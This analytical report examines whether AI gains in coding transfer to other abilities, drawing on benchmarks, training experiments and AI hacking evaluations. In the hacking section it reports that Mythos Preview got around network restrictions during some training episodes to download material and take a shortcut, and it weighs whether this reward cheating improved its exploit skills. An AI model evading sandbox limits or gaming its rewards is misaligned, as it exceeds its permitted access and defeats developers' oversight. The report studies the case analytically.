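If Kearns is right, the effect of the self-reinforcing loop depends on what it improves. If automated researchers found ways to get the benefits of a much larger model from the same chips, scores should rise in every field. If they mostly built better training environments for coding, the general factor would give little reason to expect persuasion to improve too. The AI Futures Project's model assumes something close to the first case.

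### More than one scale

A single scale also can't rank models and people together. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done the opposite. An analysis from August 2026 therefore placed models and several groups of people on four scales. On scientific knowledge, models had passed every human group, including committees of experts, though the analysts thought this reflected broad recall more than the ability to do science. On long agentic tasks, the best models about matched skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

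The same models stood at different levels relative to people in different fields, which is direct evidence of lag. The four scales also predicted scores withheld from the analysis better than one scale did. But the analysts had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker, and they had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Without those assumptions, repeated runs produced different scales. The unevenness is well supported, but the division into these four abilities is much less certain. None of the four measures persuasion or long-term strategy.

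Krakauer looked for narrower abilities by subtracting the general factor from the scores. Competition mathematics and hard science questions still went together, as did school arithmetic and short coding exercises, and models that did relatively well on one pair tended to do relatively badly on the other. He takes this as a sign of specialisation, but some of the pattern comes from the subtraction itself. Subtracting a model's average from its five scores leaves remainders that add up to zero, so if some are high, others must be low. If the remainders vary equally across the five tests, their average correlation will be −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairings could still be real, because the subtraction doesn't determine which tests go together.

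One of his raw correlations bears directly on whether gains in programming would spread to other abilities. Scores for writing short programs were almost uncorrelated with scores on a hard test of general knowledge (0.04), though the comparison may include as few as five models.

### One deep ability or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do all of this work at once because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

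AI history has examples of both narrow and broad ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

Correlations look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because it suggests that Anthropic's work on agents didn't improve mathematics equally. Epoch AI sees developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, but not conclusive, because training on that data might also transfer well to other tasks.

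For most skills to arrive with little extra work, Kokotajlo and Lifland need the deep world, where scores rise together because the skills share an underlying general ability. The contingent world, where scores rise together because developers work on many skills at once, supports Reed less than it first appears to, because it fits the middle position equally well. Epoch AI sees no reason in principle why developers couldn't cover every skill this way, as long as growth continues to fund the work.

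If Paleka is right that broad, unplanned gains are mostly over, AI has moved from the deep world towards the contingent one. Krakauer's figures support this weakly. The first component explained 92% of the variance on four tests among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Four models are too few to establish a change.

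Controlled training experiments can separate the explanations more clearly. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that hasn't leaked into their training, and checking whether scores rise with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles come close to what Epoch AI had in mind. Each is a small game on a grid of coloured cells, with a few keys to press or cells to click. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation tried every game on ten people and kept only those that at least two could finish on their first encounter. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the foundation deliberately made these unlike the public ones.

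The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level an AI completes, it is

min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is roughly the number of actions that the median successful person took and a is the number the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and levels the AI doesn't finish score nothing.

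Squaring makes progress look more sudden. An AI that finished every level but took five times as many actions as a person would score 4%. If it then became as efficient as a person, it would score 100%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
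| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the July score in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and The Decoder reports the score for Opus 5. Mowshowitz gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

On the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. A second set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on this second set-up, and GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%. By September, then, the OpenAI model's remaining shortfall on the standard set-up came mostly from losing its earlier reasoning between moves. A low score can result from the tools around a model as well as from a missing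 skill.

Skill at the foundation's older puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, hadn't carried over to these games. In those puzzles, the solver sees a few grids before and after some change and has to work out the rule. GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on both, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported in July, but only 7.8% on the games. The contingent explanation predicts this kind of gap. But OpenAI's next leading model scored eight times as much on the games about two months later, so the lag was short.

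Programming ability seems to have helped. Zeng and colleagues built software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens on the grid, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this software and 13% without it. GPT-6 Astra kept compact, code-like notes without being told to. When it could also run code, it wrote a program to get through one game's maze, then others to handle combat and predict moving guards. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, set up an open model as a coding agent that ran on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 in the foundation's competition.

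This is a case of conversion, and it works well here because the games, as ARC Prize notes, have fixed rules and definite goals. A program can capture such rules completely, but it could only approximate a rival company or a jury, and the AI would have fewer chances to find out where the approximation was wrong.

The action counts are also evidence about whether AI can learn from fewer examples than people. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The baseline came from members of the public with no special skill at puzzles. At least in this restricted setting, AI now works out unfamiliar rules from less experience than a typical person needs, which supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's expectation about data efficiency. The result doesn't show that a model can learn a job over months, because the model learned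 within a single game and its underlying network stayed the same.

How far the result supports the deep explanation depends on what the models practised beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have said publicly whether they trained on similar games. OpenAI had previously trained its o3 model on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize also believes that later models had seen a lot of ARC-style material, whether or not their developers intended it. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning even though the question didn't include it.

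A developer could go further by having a model invent thousands of small games, solve them and learn from its successes. Keeping the test games private prevents memorisation but not this kind of practice. If developers trained models this way, the scores show that directed training in one set of games carries over to others with different rules, which would be useful but fairly narrow spread. If they didn't, the models became good at something new without anyone aiming for it, and the scores strongly support the deep explanation. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, but it can't inspect the companies' training data. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called the model impressive. He thought the key question was how robustly it can model new situations, and expected it to do best where answers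 can be checked.

### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests for uneven abilities with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the exam can also measure whether a model gets the same kind of question right every time.

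In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants, the average fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra doing best at 92.4%. Small error rates add up in long jobs. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors that it never catches, would complete a 50-step job without a mistake only 22% of the time.

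Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This agrees with Epoch AI's second component, which separates skill at agentic work from skill at vision. But the exam can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues looked for weak spots, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures.

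Developers are unlikely to have trained on these questions, which Kelly and colleagues wrote from scratch and mostly keep private. But they may well have trained on similar ones, because the categories grew out of embarrassing mistakes that people had posted on social media, where developers can also read them. A high score is therefore weak evidence of unplanned spread. The remaining errors are more informative, because they persist in models that are excellent at programming and mathematics.

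Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. If a model misreads a sign, reasoning longer from that misreading won't correct it. A self-reinforcing loop that mainly improved reasoning would probably leave many of these errors in place until humans or AIs worked on the model's vision.

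## Whether training on code improves other abilities

Researchers can use a controlled experiment to find out whether coding practice improves a model's other skills. They test a model on legal questions, train it only on coding problems, and test it again. They can then repeat the training with mathematics instead of code, keeping everything else the same. Since the experiment includes no training on law, any real improvement in the model's legal answers must have transferred from the other training. Comparing finished models can't show this, because their developers may have trained the other skills too.

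Such experiments are expensive, so most use small models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest openly available models have about a trillion.

### One field at a time

The broadest test of transfer to law and medicine comes from Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, which they later revised. They began with 18 open models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Fourteen of the models had practised code, mathematics or both. Hu and colleagues compared each with the model it started from on 16 tests. Four were in mathematics, seven in coding, and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. They measured the change in a field as

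Δ = Σ N_t R_t (A_trained,t − A_base,t) / Σ N_t R_t

where N_t is the number of problems in test t, R_t is how many times the model took the test, and A is its accuracy. Suppose a field has two tests. One has 1,000 problems, the model takes it once, and its accuracy rises by 2 points. The other has 40 problems, the model takes it 16 times, and its accuracy rises by 10 points. The change is then

(1,000 × 2 + 640 × 10) / 1,640 ≈ 5.1 points

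It would be only 2.3 points if the model took each test once. Repeating a small test makes its result less noisy, but here it also gives that test 16 times the weight.

On average, the trained models gained 2.87 points in the fields they had practised and lost 3.19 points in the others. In practised fields, the changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 30, and eight of the 18 models got worse. The median change was a gain of about 1.7 points in practised fields and a loss of about 2.5 in the others, so a few extreme models don't explain the overall pattern.

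After training on code, a model with 7 billion parameters improved on six of the nine tests outside coding, including all four in mathematics, but its overall score outside coding fell by 23 points. LegalBench, a collection of legal questions, may explain much of that loss. The model's accuracy on it fell from 61.7% to 17.5%, though this could produce such a large overall loss only if LegalBench supplies a very large share of the questions. The model may have become worse at law, or it may have stopped giving its answers in the form the scoring software expects.

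The 18 models also differ in their training methods and data, so Hu and colleagues ran their own experiment. They made three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained each on 40,000 problems from a different field, using the same settings. None improved significantly outside its own field, and the copies trained on mathematics and code got significantly worse at problems from other fields. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points elsewhere.

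Training on code improved mathematical ability, and vice versa. Among the 18 models, those trained only on code gained 9.5 points in coding and 15.4 in mathematics, while those trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 in mathematics and 4.8 in coding. In the controlled experiment, however, transfer was stronger from mathematics to code than from code to mathematics. Neither kind of training helped with law, medicine or finance, where models trained on code, mathematics or both lost an average of 0.27 points.

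Training on the less structured fields seemed to help the structured ones. The third copy, which had practised general knowledge questions, got significantly better at mathematics and no worse at coding. Hu and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning contains most of what structured reasoning needs. The evidence for this half of the asymmetry is much weaker. The same copy got worse at the knowledge tests, although its score on its practice questions had risen by 71% during training. The 18 models show large average gains from less structured training, but the two that had practised finance did worse on most of the mathematics and coding tests.

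To look for an explanation in how models reason, Hu and colleagues had one model solve 1,470 test problems and another label each step of its reasoning as, for example, planning, calculating or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between fields, on a scale where 0 means an identical mix. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions. The last figure fits the finding that coding practice didn't help with law. But the difference between two fields is the same whichever one a model trains on, so it can't explain why training on one would help with the other but not the reverse.

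### Drawing out what a model already knows

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six fields, one field at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose whichever field the model practised. Scores in logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a short program will do without running it) hardly rose unless the model practised that field itself. Practice at writing programs therefore did little even for the closely related skill of reading them.

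Cheng and colleagues think pretraining covers mathematics, code and science so thoroughly that almost any practice draws out what the model already knows, while less familiar skills have to be learned. Practice in other fields raised scores on easy coding and mathematics tests, but raised them much less on hard ones. When they trained the model on harder mathematics problems, it gained 6.3 points on one competition test and lost 9.2 on a test of simple programs.

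If this is right, skills that people have written a lot about, such as persuasion, should be the easiest to improve by practising something else. But people have also written a vast amount about law and medicine, and Hu's models didn't improve at either. Familiarity from pretraining may be necessary for this kind of transfer, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

The starting model also matters. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave the same coding practice to two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, a base version and an "instruct" version that developers had also trained to follow instructions.

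| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mathematics | 56.4 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 10.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Number game | 1.1 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Truth-teller puzzles | 17.9 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 0.3 | 31.2 | 31.5 | 32.1 |

Coding practice raised the instruct version's scores on four of the five tests and lowered the base version's scores on four. Some of these changes are tiny. The competition has 30 questions, so a 3.3-point change is one question. Li and colleagues think the rigid format of the coding exercises made the base version present its other answers in ways the scoring software couldn't read. The opposite may have happened with the logic-grid puzzles, where the base version's score rose from almost zero to the instruct version's starting score. It more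 likely learned to give answers the software could score than learned to solve the puzzles from writing programs.

This problem affects the whole literature because test scores depend on both a model's skill and how consistently it answers in the expected format. Training on a few thousand exercises in one field can change that consistency in every field.

### Why the experiments disagree

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion than Hu and colleagues. They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics alone, once by reinforcement learning and once by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

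Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four other reasoning tests, including coding and science, from 30% to 51%. It also raised the average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, from 46% to 53%. Imitation raised the reasoning average to 45%, but cut the average on the tests that need little reasoning to 29% or 21%, depending on the style of solution. A survey of more than 20 finished models showed the same difference between the two methods. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings and word choice much less than imitation did, so it preserved more of the model's existing abilities.

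The models' starting points probably explain much of the difference from Hu's result. Huan's base model had not yet learned to reason at length before answering. Mathematics practice teaches this skill, which helps in almost every field, but a model can learn it only once. The model in Hu's main experiment had already learned it by imitating a larger model. When Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics training on a model that had not learned this skill, its scores in the other fields rose by 1.4 points instead of falling. Today's leading models learned it long ago, so in this respect they are more like the model in Hu's main experiment.

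Learning to use a tool may be another lesson of this kind. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write and run short programs while solving mathematics problems, then tested them on science and general questions. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.7% without the tool and 38.7% with it, because it used the tool badly. After training on mathematics alone, it averaged 53.2% with the tool. The corresponding averages for the 32-billion-parameter model were 51.8%, 46.6% and 62.0%.

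As in the ARC-AGI-3 games, this is partly because the model can turn the problem into a programming task. A model that can program can calculate a chemical equilibrium without knowing much chemistry.

### Working habits

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a way of working carried over. The same happened in newer experiments with longer tasks and, in some cases, much larger models.

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in conversation with a "teacher" model that had the answers. The training did not improve the model's first attempts at coding problems, but it helped the model improve more in response to feedback. Training on code likewise helped it use feedback on mathematics. This ability to use feedback would be useful in almost any job, but Cook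 and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and code.

The largest model in these experiments is Kimi K2.7 Code, an open coding model with a trillion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained it on 1,700 more programming and command-line tasks. Its reward was the share of hidden checks it passed, or zero if it broke something that had worked before. The model then did better on all six outside tests, four of which appeared after the researchers had collected their tasks. On one test of adding features to existing software, its score rose from 31% to 43%. On a set of 20 very large projects, some of which would take an expert up to 400 hours, it completed five, up from one before the training.

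Mehta and colleagues read and compared the model's work from before and after training. Before training, it usually did most of a job but missed one requirement, or tested only the cases it had already thought of. Its median failed attempt on the feature-adding test passed 86% of the checks for the new feature. After training, it worked through the whole specification and looked for ways to prove itself wrong. In one case, it had to write a program to unpack compressed files but had none to test it on, so it first wrote a program to make some. They conclude that the training taught "a way of finishing work" and little new knowledge.

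Better habits could also matter in other fields, and they help most where the model already knows nearly everything it needs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a job has 20 independent requirements and fails if the model misses any of them. If greater care raises its reliability on each from 97% to 99%, its success rate rises from 54% to 82%. But if one of the 20 is a judgement that it gets right only 30% of the time however careful it is, such as what a regulator will tolerate, the same improvement on the other 19 raises its success rate from 17% to 25%.

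All six of the tests for Kimi were software or command-line work, although some of the tasks involved science or security. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether such habits carry over between less similar kinds of work. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering, and its score on a difficult test of software repair rose by 5.8 points, from 20.5% to 26.3%. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), reports gains of 2.8 to 9.6 points on four other outside tests. In both office and software work, the trained model was better at choosing its next goal, keeping track of the overall aim, and checking that it had finished.

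This is good evidence for Lifland's argument that long-horizon agency is a general skill. But it is evidence that training on office work improves coding, and the self-reinforcing loop depends on transfer in the other direction, from coding to other abilities. Surge AI employees also wrote all three papers, and the company sells training tasks, so it would benefit if customers believed that a small number of tasks improves a model broadly.

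Evidence on whether gains in programming spread to other abilities is less complete. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments for a Chinese model with 309 billion parameters. Its developers found that this training also improved the model at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. But because improving one skill tended to make others worse, which they call the "see-saw" effect, they trained a separate specialist for each field and then had a single model learn from all of them. Even so, the combined model's creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

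Transfer can fail even within programming. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) warns that a model trained on one kind of coding task can become too specialised to do others well. It identified steps that many coding jobs share, such as exploring unfamiliar files, and built simple exercises for them. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on these exercises improved by 25.4 points on one test of software repair without practising software repair. By analogy, a developer who wanted coding practice to improve negotiation would do best to choose exercises that share steps with negotiation, which would already be partly deliberate training in negotiation. Coding agents evidently haven't become general by themselves, since *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) concluded from simulated business tasks that they "still do not generalize to complex business workflows".

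### Code in pretraining

Developers also include a lot of code in pretraining, and this may affect reasoning differently from later practice. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which models trained on code reasoned better than models trained only on ordinary text, even when the questions were in plain English. One careful comparison found the benefit in mathematics and in tasks that require building a meaning out of parts, such as turning a sentence into a formal query.

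Adding code to the training data leaves less room for other material, which can weaken some abilities. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports results from small models pretrained on nine data mixtures that were 25%, 35% or 45% code. In models with about a billion parameters, a larger share of code was strongly correlated with lower scores on two tests of everyday physical common sense (−0.94 and −0.77). This may be because code rarely describes physical events, such as a glass breaking when it falls. A larger share of code was also correlated with higher scores on a test of social reasoning (0.51). A real gain there might help with persuasion, but with nine mixtures a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the physical common sense results do.

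Leading models already benefit from having some code in their pretraining data. AI systems could write more code for training, but the experiments give no reason to expect that adding it to an already large supply would improve strategy or persuasion.

### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

Leading models are probably far larger than most of the models in these experiments, and their developers train them on many more tasks. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters, which suggests that size isn't decisive, at least within that range. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models may transfer less because they specialise more thoroughly, but their evidence is poor. In one model family, the 14-billion-parameter base model scored 5% on a test of simple programs, while the 3-billion-parameter one scored 67%. The larger model can't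 really have been so much worse at programming. It probably wasn't answering properly, so its large gains after training are weak evidence about how size affects transfer.

The experiments on larger models found more transfer, but they also used long tasks with many steps, while the small-model studies mostly used short questions. Cook's small model also learned a transferable habit, so the kind of task may matter more than the number of parameters. A fair test would train models of several sizes on both kinds of coding task and then test them all on the same unrelated work.

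The choice of test matters just as much. The tests furthest from programming in any of these experiments are Hu's questions on law and medicine. A model answers them in one go, mostly from knowledge of the subject, and can't look anything up, try a different approach or check its work against a client's instructions. A week of real legal work involves all three, so careful working habits learned from code might help there even though they didn't help with the exam questions. None of the experiments measured whether training on code makes a model better at persuading a person or planning against a rival.

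## Hacking

If gains in programming spread anywhere beyond AI research, they should spread to hacking. Hackers mainly read code to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that could let someone misuse the software, and write exploits for them. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner never allowed, such as reading a secret file. Many flaws are very hard to exploit, so skill at finding them doesn't by itself make an AI dangerous.

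### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and withheld it from the public because it was too good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit known flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, from earlier that year, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

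Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They describe the capabilities as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If they are right, general improvements transferred to hacking on a large scale, taking it from almost nothing to expert level within months even though nobody had aimed for that skill.

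Outside testers also found a large improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on hacking exercises of varying difficulty. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version of the model finished in six of ten. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

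In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated an equivalent figure of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's data. If both trends continued, hacking would fall another half a month behind programming with each doubling. That difference may not be real, since leaving out a single model could move the hacking estimate to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had beaten the hacking trend by a wide margin. These figures don't measure how far hacking lags behind programming, but they suggest that the lag has hardly grown.

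### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The index mostly measures skill at exploiting flaws, and the evidence of a jump in that skill is strong. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview built exploits that gave it full control of that software for 21 of the flaws. No other model with the same tools did so for any of them.

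The best models could already nearly max out every test Epoch AI had for finding flaws, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations were recording. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models, so organisations were also searching much harder. An older model might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

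The curl project is the main contrary case. Its volunteers maintain a widely used code library for transferring data, which is among the most heavily checked software in the world, and had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

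The curl result is hard to interpret, though, because there may have been little left to find. A better comparison would give two models the same code and the same budget. One of Anthropic's internal tests came close to this by giving each model one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. Mythos Preview's advantage per dollar would be smaller if its attempts cost more. On the Firefox test, which requires exploits, the increase was about ninetyfold.

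A modest general improvement could produce both results, because an exploit often needs many steps to work in a row. For an exploit with ten independent steps, raising a model's reliability on each step from 60% to 95% raises its overall success rate from 0.6% to 60%.

### Whether Anthropic trained the skill

One AI researcher doubted Anthropic's explanation as soon as it appeared. The researcher had no inside information, but suspected that Mythos Preview was the first Claude model to get serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending software. The argument for this was indirect:

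1. Hacking is almost ideal for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. There is a vast supply of free software to practise on, and it's much easier to tell whether an attack worked than to devise one.
2. Anthropic already had most of what it needed, from training models to program and from testing their hacking skills for safety reasons.
3. The model improved enormously at security, substantially at programming and less at most other things. Making a model larger usually brings modest gains across the board, whereas a spike in one skill usually comes from training for that skill.

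The first two points show that this training would have been easy, which isn't evidence that it happened. The third is weaker evidence than it could be, because the spike doesn't appear in every security test. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on the Hugging Face forum about the model's scores, compares the model with Opus 4.6. The score rose from 66.6% to 83.1% on CyberGym, which tests models on reproducing known flaws, and from 53.4% to 77.8% on a hard programming test. The failure rate roughly halved on both. The spike is in writing exploits, where tasks take many steps, and that alone could produce a spike without any special training.

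A third possibility is that the model practised hacking by accident. Anthropic disclosed that in about 0.01% of training episodes, Mythos Preview got around network restrictions and downloaded material that let it take a shortcut. A writer on an online forum estimated that training included hundreds of millions of episodes, which would mean it did this tens of thousands of times. The writer was about 70% confident that rewards for this kind of cheating had noticeably improved the model's hacking. Others replied that repeating the same few tricks would make a model more inclined to hack but not much better at it. If the writer is right, Anthropic's statement that it did not "explicitly" train the skill is true but leaves out an important way that training improved it.

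### Models without security training

Anthropic's later models provide better evidence. Quartz (2026) reported that the company withheld security training from Claude Opus 5, released in July, as it had from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs in which it found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
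| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Full-control exploits on ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 wrote six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, and about fifty times as many exploits on ExploitBench, though neither model had security training. This is the best evidence so far that general improvement can make a model much better at hacking, and it supports Anthropic's main claim about Mythos Preview.

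The comparison with Mythos 5 suggests the opposite. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability, and ahead on some. Opus 5 was almost as good at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them, as one would expect if the Mythos models had practised writing exploits. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was only modestly better at this than Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview probably already had most of the lead in April. The lead also lasted, since Anthropic found that the next version, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every security test.

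Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in other ways too, so something besides training on exploits could explain the difference. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and found it about as capable as the Mythos models at attacking simulated networks. It completed the 32-step attack in eight of ten attempts. Any extra exploit training the Mythos models received evidently made little difference in these tests.

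Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many security tasks it used to train Mythos Preview, but an experiment would be more informative. Researchers could make two copies of a partly trained model, then train one on security exercises and the other on the same amount of ordinary programming. They would have to make sure that neither copy could cheat by breaking out of its training environment. They would then test both on flaws discovered after this training. If the programming copy did nearly as well as the security copy, Anthropic's explanation would be right. If it could find flaws but rarely exploit them, the sceptical researcher would be right.

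While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking skills. The model still improved at programming, but Anthropic didn't say how well the efforts to reduce hacking worked. If a developer can hold back hacking without holding back programming, the two skills must be at least partly separate.

OpenAI has been more open about training for security. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, to identify software vulnerabilities. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* describes it as the first model OpenAI trained directly for such work. Its predecessor was already better at security than any earlier OpenAI model, so the company's models had been improving without direct training. Transfer and direct training may both have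 contributed to the results of OpenAI's later models, so those results can't be used to separate the two effects.

### The newest models

AISI has since built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. In December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, no security team was watching the network, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.

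The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

GPT-6 Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. These unfamiliar puzzles have little subject matter in common with hacking, so large gains in both at once suggest GPT-6 Astra had become more capable in general. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained it for both.

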